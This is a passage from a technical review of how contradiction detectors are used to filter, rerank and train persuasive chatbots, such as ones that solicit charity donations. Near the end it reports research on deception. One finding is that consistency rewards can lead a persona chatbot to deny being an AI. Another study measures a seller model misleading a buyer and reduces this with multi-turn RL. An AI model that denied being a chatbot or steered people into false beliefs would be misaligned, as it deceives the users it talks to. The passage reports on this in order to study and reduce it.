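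With the full transcript, Claude caught 95% of the contradictory drafts. It wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary drafts and 8% of the look-alikes. Gemini's results were similar. Panda works for a company that sells a product for this task, but that product was far from the best. It caught only 42% of the contradictions, though it almost never raised a false alarm. The main reason for caution is the small sample. With 38 contradictory drafts, Claude's true recall could plausibly be between 83% and 99%.

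The precision formula shows what these improvements would mean in practice. The tests differ, so the rows below aren't a strict ranking, and the RoBERTa row uses the lower estimate of its false alarm rate:

| Detector | Recall | Harmless turns flagged | Precision if 50% of turns are contradictions | If 4.3% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise RoBERTa (2020) | 74% | 10.5% | 88% | 24% | 7% |
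| GPT-5 as judge | 87% | 8% | 92% | 33% | 10% |
| Claude with full transcript | 95% | 5% | 95% | 46% | 16% |

Recall has improved a lot, but if one turn in a hundred is a contradiction, about five in six of Claude's flags would still be wrong. At that rate, a detector with Claude's recall would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless turns for half of its flags to be right.

Using two detectors together may reduce errors. *LegalWiz*, a 2025 study of contradictions in legal documents, found that an NLI classifier had a recall of 81.6% but a precision of only 37.3%, while a language model had a recall of 76.3% and a precision of 74.4%. Using the classifier to find suspicious passages and the language model to check them gave an F1 of 89.5. These scores may be too high, because the reference set came partly from what the detectors themselves had found. Legal documents are also very different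 from chat.

### Which conflicts cause the errors?

Contradictions that change only a number are hard to detect. If a persuader first claims that a dollar buys three meals and later that it buys five, a model that compares the overall meaning of the two sentences may treat them as agreeing because they are almost identical. Shil and Samui tested GPT-4o as a judge with the full history and reported an F1 of 47 for changed numbers, 59 for opposites, and 62 for negations. Their own graph-based system scored 71, 77 and 89 on the same three types. However, they used only six conversations, each written to test a particular part of their system, so this is weak evidence about ordinary dialogue. They found that the system failed most often when it extracted facts badly or didn't recognize two names for the same thing.

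Conflicts that depend on common sense are even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues asked models to sort users' messages into normal dialogue, explicit revisions and implicit conflicts, such as asking for a late-night jazz show on a trip with young children. GPT-5.5 recognized 11% of the implicit conflicts, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Kimi K2.6 55%. The models mostly mistook the rest for normal dialogue. A model with only four billion parameters reached 84% after training for the task, although its training data followed the same definitions as the test. Some labels are also debatable, since parents could hire a babysitter and go to the jazz show.

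These models were looking for conflicts. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues instead had 16 models just reply to messages containing implicit conflicts. On average, the models detected the conflict about 20% of the time. A persuader is therefore unlikely to detect many such conflicts unless a separate step checks for them.

The distance between contradictory statements causes errors mainly when a detector can't read the whole conversation. Some of the systems Panda tested first retrieve a few relevant passages and check the draft against those. With Gemini, this approach's recall fell from 84% in shorter conversations to 62% in those with 620 turns or more. Claude's recall didn't fall when it had the full transcript, although only 13 of the contradictory drafts were in the longer conversations. Donation dialogues are short enough to fit in a single prompt, so distance should rarely cause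 errors there.

For persuasion, the most worrying errors involve people who legitimately change their minds. If the woman offers ten cents after all, a good reply might be "I know you said money was tight, so thank you for the ten cents." A detector could flag this reply because it seems to conflict with her earlier refusal, even though it's what a successful persuader should write.

Panda's look-alike drafts include messages like this, which openly acknowledge that someone has changed their mind. Given the full transcript, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 63% of the look-alikes and Claude 8%. Claude's rate rose to 50% when it was given a few excerpts instead. A pairwise detector always works from excerpts, so it may have the same weakness. If so, its false alarms would be concentrated in the conversations where persuasion had worked.

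Developers can tell an LLM judge how to handle these cases. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark that tests persuaders on simulated persuadees, uses an LLM judge to check whether each persuadee stays in character. The judge's prompt includes the instruction "Do not call a reasoned change of mind a contradiction." A classifier would have to learn this distinction from examples, and neither Dialogue NLI nor DECODE was designed to provide them.

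### Evidence from persuasive conversations

Nobody appears to have published the precision or recall of a contradiction detector on donation dialogues. The closest figures come from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) used a detector for broken commitments to study games between humans and Cicero, an AI player. On a sample of about 4,800 messages, the detector's recall was 0.71 and its precision was 0.51, so about half of its flags were wrong.

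This detector looks for broken promises rather than conflicting statements, so the figures are only a rough guide. It couldn't detect a betrayal when a player had agreed to an alliance without promising anything specific, and contradiction detectors probably have a similar weakness. A persuader that claims to "support" a charity would be hard to catch, because the claim could be true even if the persuader had never given it any money.

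Work on other dialogue rules suggests that a better prompt won't fix every detector error. *CompliBench* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell when a chatbot broke its operator's guidelines. The judges penalized too many acceptable turns and also missed real violations, mostly because they misjudged which guidelines applied. After training on the benchmark's data, an eight-billion-parameter model matched or beat the much larger ones. Together with the results from Sato and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, this makes a good case for collecting labelled contradictions from real donation dialogues, along with plenty of harmless changes of mind.

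## What happens when a detector filters or reranks replies?

In published tests, filtering and reranking made chatbots contradict themselves less often, but the improvement was much smaller by human judgment than by the detectors' own counts. Most of these tests used open-domain chat, and the rest used a negotiation game or recommendation dialogues.

A detector can be useful for filtering or reranking replies even if most of its flags are wrong. When it wrongly flags a good reply, the system can often send another good one instead. Missed contradictions matter more because the system may send them.

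### Lowering a candidate's score

Welleck and colleagues used their Dialogue NLI classifier to rerank the replies of a chatbot with a written profile. The chatbot scores a list of candidates, and the classifier compares each candidate with every sentence in the profile. The new score is

s_rerank = s − λ · (s₁ − s_k) · s_contradict

where:

- s is the candidate's original score
- s_contradict is 0 if the classifier finds no contradiction with the profile, and otherwise its highest confidence in any contradiction it finds
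- s₁ and s_k are the original scores of the candidates ranked first and kth
- λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 turns it off

Multiplying by s₁ − s_k scales the penalty to the gap between the top score and the kth score. With λ = 1, a top-ranked candidate that certainly contradicts the profile falls to the score of the kth candidate. Welleck and colleagues used λ = 1 and k = 10.

In their example, the profile includes "i love country music", but the chatbot's two highest-scoring replies say the opposite. The classifier's confidence that they contradict the profile is about 1. If the tenth candidate scored 0.100, the full penalty would be 0.261 − 0.100 = 0.161:

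| Candidate | Original score | s_contradict | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes. i do not like country though." | 0.261 | 1 | 0.100 |
| "i hate country music. you?" | 0.203 | 1 | 0.042 |
| "do you like country music?" | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| "i really like country. do you have any pets?" | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| "cool, what is your favorite type of music? mine is country." | 0.142 | 0 | 0.142 |

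The reply that now ranks first is a question, which doesn't contradict the profile because it makes no claim. The formula also never discards a candidate. If the detector is equally confident that every candidate contradicts the profile, all their scores drop by the same amount, and the system sends the same contradictory reply it would have sent without reranking.

This reranker checks replies only against the profile, and Welleck and colleagues left checking against earlier turns to future work. A donation chatbot without a profile could instead check replies against a list of its own earlier claims. When Lewis and colleagues removed such a list from VISTA, most of the language models they tested became worse at detecting contradictions, especially the weaker ones.

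### Results with a profile

Welleck and colleagues built three test sets to provoke contradictions about what a speaker has, what they like or what traits they have. Each example offered the chatbot 31 candidate replies: the real one, ten that agreed with the speaker's profile, ten that contradicted it, and ten random ones.

| Test set | Contradiction ranked first, before | After | Real reply ranked first, before | After |
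|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haves | 32.5% | 8.96% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

Reranking reduced contradictions on all three sets without making the chatbot worse at picking the real reply. But the test favoured the classifier, because the contradictions were made by the same kind of fact-swapping as its training data. Every list also contained at least eleven replies that fitted the profile, so the reranker always had a consistent one to choose.

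The improvement was smaller when people chatted with the system. Welleck and colleagues collected 100 conversations with reranking and 100 without, and asked each person to mark the chatbot's contradictions. The share of turns marked as contradictions fell from 0.23 to 0.19. Adjusted for how strict each person was, the share fell from 0.25 to 0.16. The adjusted rates have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06, so the drop of 0.09 is about as large as its uncertainty. Reranking probably helped, but this experiment alone is weak evidence.

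### Choosing among BlenderBot's replies

Nie and colleagues tried reranking with BlenderBot, a chatbot that writes its own replies. They used their best pairwise detector, which doesn't need a profile.

They generated candidates in two ways. Beam search builds several replies in parallel and keeps the ten most probable at each step. Top-k sampling draws each word at random from the 40 most probable options, so repeated runs produce more varied replies. Nie and colleagues describe the sampled lists as containing 40 replies. They also tested sample-and-rank, which uses no detector. It samples 20 replies and sends the one the model gives the highest probability.

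| Method | Flagged by the detector | Contradictions according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, reranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, reranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Sample-and-rank | 29.6% | 29.0% |

All the rates are high because BlenderBot had already contradicted itself in half of the test conversations.

With top-k sampling, reranking removed almost all contradictions by the detector's count but only about a fifth by the human count. Nie and colleagues expected the detector's figures to be too low because the same detector was used to choose the replies. Among 40 varied replies, there is nearly always one that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not that reply is consistent.

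The human figure is still worse than the detector's earlier results would predict. Suppose it caught 74% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 10.5% of harmless replies, as in the unbalanced test described earlier. If the system then picked any unflagged reply at random, the share of contradictions would fall from 31.8% to

0.318 · 0.26 / (0.318 · 0.26 + 0.682 · 0.895) ≈ 12%.

People found 25.6%, roughly what this formula gives for a detector that catches only a third of contradictions. This may be because a detector repeats its mistakes. If it doesn't recognize that a stay-at-home mom has children, it will probably pass every rewording of "I don't have any kids yet", so generating more candidates won't help.

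Reranking reduced the number of flagged replies less with beam search because the candidates were too similar. Many were slight rewordings of the top reply, so when the detector flagged that reply, it flagged them too. If each of the ten candidates independently had a 38.1% chance of being flagged, all ten would be flagged less than once in 10,000 times. In practice, the reranked system still sent a flagged reply 22.7% of the time.

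When people judged the replies, however, reranking helped both methods about equally, by 6.3 percentage points for beam search and 6.2 for top-k sampling. Switching from beam search to top-k sampling without a detector helped about as much (6.5 points). Sample-and-rank did even better without a detector, and reranked top-k sampling beat it by only 3.4 points. Developers should therefore compare a reranker with a better way of generating replies, as well as with their current system.

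### When every candidate fails

PersRFI also filters its candidates, using its simpler checker. Unlike a reranker, a filter can reject every candidate, so the system needs a rule for that case. It can generate more candidates, send the one with the lowest contradiction score, use a stock reply, or stay silent. Stock replies are unlikely to contradict anything, but a persuader that keeps using them will repeat itself, which users also dislike.

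Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, measured how often even a perfect filter would reject every candidate reply. They gave each chatbot a line it had supposedly just written, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", followed by a yes-or-no question such as "Are you in North Carolina?", where the consistent answer is yes, or "Aren't you in South Carolina?", where it is no. A classifier then judged whether each of ten candidate replies meant yes or no.

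These results are for the largest BlenderBot model tested. Nucleus sampling is like top-k sampling, but the number of words it chooses from varies. Diverse beam search is designed to make the candidates differ more.

| Method | Correct answer | Lists with at least one consistent reply | Consistent replies in those lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Yes | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| Beam search | No | 76.8% | 73.7% |
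| Diverse beam search | Yes | 99.9% | 75.8% |
| Diverse beam search | No | 98.1% | 47.8% |
| Nucleus sampling | Yes | 100% | 75.5% |
| Nucleus sampling | No | 99.4% | 46.2% |

For almost a quarter of the questions that call for a no, ordinary beam search produces only contradictions, so even a perfect filter would have no reply to send. Nucleus sampling nearly solves this problem, but more than half of its replies to questions that call for a no are contradictions. Using it is worthwhile if the detector is reliable, but an unreliable detector may let more contradictions through.

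Generating more candidates with beam search has a similar drawback. When one version of DialoGPT, another chatbot, generated 40 candidates instead of 10, every list contained a consistent reply. But for questions that call for a no, the share of candidates that were consistent fell from 67% to 58%.

A persuadee might well ask this kind of question, such as "Didn't you say you hadn't given anything?" In their later collection of chatbot contradictions, Sato and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions worded as statements, like "So you've donated?", were especially likely to draw contradictions. On average, 2.77 of the eight models contradicted themselves in reply. A system could save computation by generating extra candidates only after such questions.

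### Cicero's message filters

The most developed example of filtering comes from negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player. According to Meta, Cicero first plans moves for itself and the player it is talking to, then writes several candidate messages to fit the plan and filters them.

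One group of Cicero's filters screens for nonsense, including contradictions of earlier messages and false statements about the board. Its 16 classifiers were trained to distinguish real players' messages from corrupted or badly generated ones. Some of the corrupted messages had the wrong place names. If any classifier's score exceeds its threshold, Cicero doesn't send the message.

On 362 messages labelled by experts, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense but also rejected many good messages. The developers set the thresholds using another 1,448 messages, of which 348 were nonsense. The final settings caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all messages, so only about a third of the flags were right and more than half of the sensible messages were rejected. In games against people, the classifiers rejected 53% of messages. This was workable because Cicero could write another message.

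Rejecting so many messages could have made Cicero dull, since a message like "ok" is unlikely to contain a mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues measured the length of the remaining messages and how often they mentioned things specific to the game. They found little change, although this required choosing the classifiers carefully. A donation chatbot would need a similar check, because a filter could remove specific claims about the charity more often than vague encouragement.

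Another filter compares each message with Cicero's private plan and rejects messages that make the planned moves seem less likely. In a test of 1,013 messages, 20 of which were real mismatches, it caught 65% of the mismatches but rejected 24% of all messages. About 95% of its flags were therefore wrong. Unlike a transcript-based detector, though, this filter can catch a promise that is consistent with every earlier message but not with what Cicero is about to do.

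Simpler rules handled repetition and some fabrications. Cicero couldn't send exactly the same message twice in a turn. A list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", kept it from inventing details about its life or past games. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the repetition rule caught 3.8% and the blocked phrases 0.8%. A donation chatbot could block "my daughter" in the same way, but this would also block harmless sentences containing those words.

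The filters still missed some contradictions. In one game, Cicero asked Italy about moving to Venice and later wrote that it wasn't a fan of the idea. The human player objected, "You suggested I move to Venice!" Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans or made false statements about the game. They suspect these mistakes didn't lead more players to think Cicero was an AI because the games were played under time pressure and humans sometimes make similar mistakes.

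Cicero ranked in the top 10% of league participants who had played more than one game, but this doesn't show that the filters helped it persuade anyone. In simulated games against bots that imitated human players, removing the filters left its scores the same or better. Removing them also let Cicero send more messages, and the bots responded more to the number of messages than to their content, so these results are weak evidence about human opponents. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides stronger evidence, from about two dozen games between humans and Cicero. It concluded that Cicero won through strategy and still had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

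### Rewriting a flagged reply

A system can also repair a reply instead of discarding it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Goal-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems via Consistency Reflection and Correction*, using chatbots that steer a conversation towards a recommendation, such as a particular film. This task is closer to persuasion than open-domain chat is, but it doesn't require the user to give anything up.

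The method has two steps. A reflection model writes a draft reply, identifies any conflict with the context, and suggests a correction. A correction model then uses the draft and the suggestion to write the final reply. The context includes the conversation so far, the user's profile, a set of facts, and the current subgoal. In one example, the draft named a film's director as its leading actor, and the final reply named two of the actual stars. GPT-4o supplied the labels and suggestions for training the reflection model.

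The table shows results with LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Knowledge F1 measures how correctly the replies use the supplied facts. Goal success is the share of cases in which the chatbot achieves the intended action and topic.

| Dataset | Knowledge F1, before | After | Goal success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuRecDial (Chinese) | 51.1 | 56.9 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
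| DuRecDial 2.0 (English) | 43.7 | 65.9 | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| TopDial (English) | 40.8 | 47.9 | 43.3% | 47.1% |

Neither measure counts contradictions. When Zhang and colleagues compared 500 pairs of replies by hand, they more often judged the rewriting system's reply to be more consistent, including with the conversation so far. But most of the improvement in goal success seems to come from keeping the chatbot to its plan. On DuRecDial, removing the check against the conversation lowered goal success from 75.0% to 73.5%, while removing the check against the subgoal lowered it to 65.7%.

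In a separate check, a small reflection model based on DialoGPT identified 227 of 242 inconsistencies (94%) and suggested an accurate correction for 205 of those (90%), or 85% of all the inconsistencies. These figures don't measure how often it tried to correct a reply that was already consistent.

It's also unclear how much the diagnosis itself helps. Replacing this reflection model with the much larger LLaMA3-8B, while keeping the same correction model, raised goal success only from 72.7% to 73.6%. Some of the benefit may come from extra training and a second attempt at the reply.

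Rewriting can also introduce new contradictions. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the rewriting system replaced unrelated crime news with news about the singer Nicholas Tse's family for a user interested in Tse. They present this as an improvement, but the new reply says that "the second child is still very young and hasn't been born yet". A rewritten reply therefore needs its own check before the system sends it, including for contradictions within a single sentence.

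## How does a detector's verdict become a training penalty?

A detector scores finished replies, while training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each reply is. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the score. That doesn't work here because the detector scores the words the model produces, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change any of them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only each reply's reward and a way to make that reply more or less probable.

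### From a flag to a weight update

Suppose the donation chatbot has told the woman that it hasn't given anything yet. To keep the numbers simple, it has only two possible next replies, each with a probability of 0.5: "They run school programmes" and "I gave them a dollar yesterday". One step of the standard method, policy gradient, goes like this:

1. The model samples some replies. Here it produces each of the two once.
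2. The detector and any other scorers grade them. Both replies earn 3 points for being fluent and on topic, but the claim about the dollar loses 2 because the detector flags it. The rewards are therefore 3 and 1.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. The average here is 2, which leaves +1 for the clean reply and −1 for the flagged one.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the clean reply more probable and the flagged one less probable.

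The formula for step 4 is

change in weights = η · (R − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, R is its reward, b is the baseline and η is the step size. The last part, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction that increases the reply's log-probability fastest. If R − b is negative, the weights move the opposite way.

In the simplest model, the clean reply has one weight, w₁, and the flagged reply has another, w₂. The clean reply's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ − w₂)). Both weights start at 0. With a step size of 1, averaging the updates from the two replies moves w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to −0.5. The clean reply's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the flagged reply's falls to 0.27.

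Without the baseline, sampling only the flagged reply would have made it more probable, because its reward of 1 is positive. This effect averages out over many samples, because training raises the clean reply's probability more, but training is noisier. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a "critic" to predict the reward from the words so far and used its prediction as the baseline. The chatbot's reward rose faster and more steadily with the critic than without it.

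Repeating these steps would push the flagged reply's probability towards zero. If developers add the KL charge described earlier, training instead maximizes

J = E[R] − β · D(p‖q)

where E[R] is the average reward under the trained policy p, q is the original policy, and β sets the size of the charge. With β = 1, the original 50/50 policy in the example scores 2. A policy that always sends the clean reply scores 3 − 0.69 = 2.31. The best possible score, 2.43, comes from sending the clean reply 88% of the time, so some contradictions survive. A smaller β would remove more of them, but it would also allow more drift of every other kind.

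Detector errors also affect the reward. The pairwise detector in Nie and colleagues' unbalanced test caught 74% of contradictions and wrongly flagged at least 10.5% of harmless turns. If each flag subtracts 2 points from the reward, a contradiction loses about 1.5 points on average and a harmless reply about 0.2. Training would therefore favor harmless replies over contradictions, even though three-quarters of the flags were wrong. This assumes that the false alarms are spread across harmless replies. If they are concentrated on replies that acknowledge a change of mind, the model will learn to stop writing those replies.

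### Which words caused the conflict?

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the penalty multiplies the entire sum. If the chatbot writes "They run school programmes, and I gave them a dollar yesterday" and the detector flags the reply, the update makes "school programmes" less probable along with "I gave them a dollar".

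Training affects the two claims differently only over many samples. "School programmes" also appears in clean replies, which push its probability back up, while the false claim continues to be penalised. PersRFI's rewards have the same limitation on a smaller scale, because Shi and colleagues apply them to individual sentences.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave each word its own value in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*. After each word, their chatbot finishes the reply in five different ways, and the average reward of the five becomes that word's value. Few of the endings would contradict anything after "They run school", but most would after "and I gave", so the penalty falls roughly where the contradiction starts. The drawback is having to write and score five extra endings for every word.

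### Lowering the probability of labelled contradictions

A model can also learn from contradictions that someone has already labelled, without sampling replies or running a detector. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, did this with the 110,000 contradictions in Dialogue NLI. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in a good reply. Their unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of each token in a bad one:

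L_UL = −Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

yₜ is the token at position t of the contradictory reply. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The penalty is therefore largest for the tokens the model is most likely to write, and it shrinks as they become improbable. Training minimizes L_MLE + α · L_UL, where L_MLE is the ordinary loss on good replies and α sets the strength of the penalty.

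This loss works on tokens, but it doesn't locate the conflict either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years, and the contradictory sentence puts it at 15 years. Only the number is wrong, but the loss penalizes every token in the sentence. The model has to learn from the good replies that the other words are fine.

It seems to do this. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. The perplexity of the "fifteen years" sentence rose from 3.1 to 17.6, while that of a consistent sentence about the same job stayed just under 4.

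Repetition is easier to penalize than contradiction, because a program can identify the repeated words and target only those. In open-domain chat, this penalty reduced repetition within replies by 89% and copying from the earlier text by 69%.

Before the training, the chatbot usually assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences, probably because a contradiction shares so many words with the statement it contradicts. Given one of each, it assigned the neutral sentence the higher probability only 18% of the time, but this rose to 78% after training. With full conversations as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary chat rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.8.

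These tests show that the model assigns lower probability to contradictions written by other people, but they don't measure how many it writes itself. Li and colleagues' human evaluations covered repetition and word choice but not contradictions. The labelled examples were also made by swapping facts, so they may not resemble the contradictions that chatbots write by accident.

### Why consistency needs a second reward

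Song and colleagues were early users of NLI verdicts as a reward, in training a chatbot on Persona-Chat. Their classifier compares a reply with every profile sentence, and the consistency reward is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability. This makes up 60% of the total reward, and the other 40% is a naturalness score from a second classifier, which estimates the probability that a human wrote the reply. They kept retraining this second classifier on the chatbot's latest replies. They also gave the chatbot some ordinary training on human replies, because reinforcement learning alone was unstable.

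With the consistency reward alone, contradictions fell from 12.1% to 7.2% of replies, but the writing got worse. Perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3, and the share of distinct two-word phrases fell from 8.2% to 5.2%. Adding the naturalness score more than reversed both changes and reduced contradictions further, to 5.6%.

A separate NLI classifier did this counting, and it may have the same blind spots as the one that supplied the reward. Human judges couldn't confirm the improvement because they labelled most of the sampled replies neutral, which left no statistically significant result on consistency. They rated the quality of the replies at 1.20 out of 2, compared with 1.12 for the best competing system.

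The detector's accuracy made little difference. Song and colleagues trained one chatbot with a classifier that was right on 81% of Dialogue NLI's test pairs, and another with a classifier that was right on 89%. The chatbots contradicted their profiles in 5.9% and 5.6% of replies, respectively.

Mesgar and colleagues used a similar reward with four parts. Consistency with the profile has a weight of 0.4, and a contradiction counts twice as much as an entailment. Similarity to the previous message has a weight of 0.16, and fluency and a lack of repeated words each have a weight of 0.22.

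With consistency as the only reward, the chatbot recited its profile. One version answered every message with "hunting" six times in a row, because its profile said it liked hunting. Their classifier's results show how differently the parts behave:

| Reward | Repeated words | Entailed by the profile | Contradicting the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 36.2% | 34.0% | 1.36% |
| Fluency only | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.20% |
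| No repetition only | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.57% |
| All four | 9.6% | 14.1% | 1.32% |

The fluency reward doesn't check for contradictions, but the chatbot trained with it produced the fewest because nearly all its replies were neutral. Developers who judge a persuasion chatbot only by its contradiction rate could therefore end up with one that says nothing specific.

Seven people judged the chatbot's replies to 100 messages before and after training with all four parts. The share they called contradictory fell from 17.7% to 14.0%, and the share they called consistent rose from 43.7% to 52.7%. Their ratings for coherence and fluency rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. Training also introduced new errors, as judges called the new reply contradictory in 15% of the cases where they had called the original consistent.

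These gains may not carry over to stronger chatbots. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Song and colleagues' method for BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot with three billion parameters. On Welleck and colleagues' test with 31 candidate replies, BlenderBot 3 ranked a contradiction first 30.6% of the time before this training and 31.2% after it.

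Shea and Yu had more success with a fixed set of about 42,000 human-written replies. A reply scores +1 if it follows from the profile and −1 if it contradicts it, according to the Dialogue NLI labels. Because the chatbot never trains on its own output, it can't drift into repetition like "hunting hunting hunting". They also multiply each penalty by the probability the model currently gives the reply, so the penalty shrinks as the reply becomes less probable, much as with the unlikelihood loss. Two versions of this method reduced contradictions to about 20%.

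Ninety people then chatted with the original chatbot or one of the two trained versions. The more consistent version raised the consistency rating from 3.66 to 4.23 out of 5 but lowered the quality rating from 3.18 to 2.72. Several users complained that it ignored what they had written and talked about its profile. The other version improved both ratings, to 3.99 and 3.35. Its training treated good replies as ordinary examples, whereas the training for the more consistent version weighted them by their probability as well.

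Shea and Yu also warn that this kind of reward encourages a chatbot with a human profile to deny being a chatbot, since admitting it would contradict the profile. Training a persuader against contradictions could therefore make a serious deception more likely.

### Training on whole conversations

People wrote the earlier turns in Shea and Yu's dataset, but a deployed chatbot has to continue from its own turns, including any mistakes in them. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes training a model on conversations it generates itself. To build better simulated users, the model is trained to play a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient. These conversations don't involve soliciting donations, but a simulated persuadee would need the same kind of consistency.

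The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama with ordinary fine-tuning on generated conversations. They then used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In this stage, Llama generates whole conversations with another language model, which plays the other speaker and isn't trained. The 70-billion-parameter judge described earlier gives each of Llama's lines a reward of 1 if it fits the speaker's written background and 0 if it doesn't.

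The researchers used the judge's other check, which compares a speaker's lines with their earlier ones, only for measurement. Untrained models already did well on it, averaging between 0.68 and 0.99. Two of the three models scored higher on this check in longer conversations, while their fit with the speaker's background got worse. The researchers suspect that once a speaker has drifted from the background, the new lines agree with each other. For example, Ethan, the brewery employee who claims to work in search and rescue, can describe several rescues without contradicting himself.

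The table shows the share of lines that fit the background. KTO is a method that learns from lines already labelled good or bad.

| Role | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper claims that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. That figure seems to be the relative rise in the chat partner's score, from 0.619 to 0.981. The share of lines that don't fit the background fell further, by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

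For the chat partner, though, ordinary fine-tuning did just as well as reinforcement learning with PPO, possibly because its training conversations included some from a more consistent model. PPO made the clearest difference for the patient. Simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist, and ordinary fine-tuning made this role less consistent. In conversations of 60 lines, 88% of the patient's lines fitted the background with PPO, compared with 57% for the original model.

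The researchers checked the judge against people's ratings of dialogue excerpts. The judge agreed with people about whether a line fitted the background 75% of the time for the chat partner, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient. Across all the checks, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other only 73% of the time. (These averages come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 77% and 69%.) The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree on these ratings.

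The same judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from Llama learning what this judge accepts. The researchers report that human ratings of the trained models supported the gains. General ability didn't suffer much. The model's win rate on a standard test of following instructions was 22.9% before training and 22.5% after.

The researchers acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes of mind. A simulated persuadee trained with this reward might never agree to donate if her background describes her as reluctant, which would make her useless for training a persuader.

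Some of the same researchers have applied multi-turn training to a persuader. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated seller to persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about the house before and after the conversation, and the seller loses reward if those beliefs have moved away from the truth. This penalty doesn't depend on contradictions. The seller receives the reward only after the conversation ends, so a loss can't be traced to the particular turn or words that misled the buyer.

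PPO reduced the measure of false beliefs from 0.42 to 0.11, but the seller's task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced the measure less, to 0.25, without lowering the task score. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured false beliefs in a charity persuasion task, where the average across models was 0.51, the highest of their four tasks. They didn't train a model on that task.

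## What did the donation experiment that used both methods find?

PersRFI, which Shi and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, uses its detectors both to reduce the reward for flagged replies during training and to filter out any that the trained model still produces. Another component, the imitator, then picks a reply like those a human expert approved.

People donated more after talking with the full system than with the chatbot it started from, but they donated slightly more again with a version that left out the reinforcement learning. Filtering alone made little difference. Most of the gain seems to come from the imitator, which isn't a contradiction detector.

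### Five facts about each speaker

The starting chatbot, ARDM, comes from *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). It is built from two copies of GPT-2, an early language model. One learns to write the persuader's lines and the other the persuadee's, and both have the whole conversation as context. In one transcript, ARDM asks "How much would you like to donate to the charity now?" after the user has refused several times. The user gave ARDM one out of five for avoiding repetition and three for consistency.

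To catch replies like this, Shi and colleagues keep a profile of each speaker. Experts studied the conversations between humans and chose five attributes that came up often, including whether the speaker has children and whether they want to donate. Classifiers fill in the values by labelling each line with a dialogue act, meaning what the line does, such as proposing a donation or refusing one. In the running example, the check works like this:

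1. The chatbot asks the woman for a donation, and a classifier labels the line "propose-donation".
2. She says she can't afford it, and another classifier labels her line "disagree-donation". Her profile now contains "want_to_donate: No".
3. One of the chatbot's next candidates is "Thanks for your donation", which implies "want_to_donate: Yes". The two values conflict, so the detector flags the candidate.

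The pairwise detectors described earlier would miss this mistake. The profile also allows for changes of mind, so if she later offers ten cents, the value changes to "Yes" and the chatbot can thank her.

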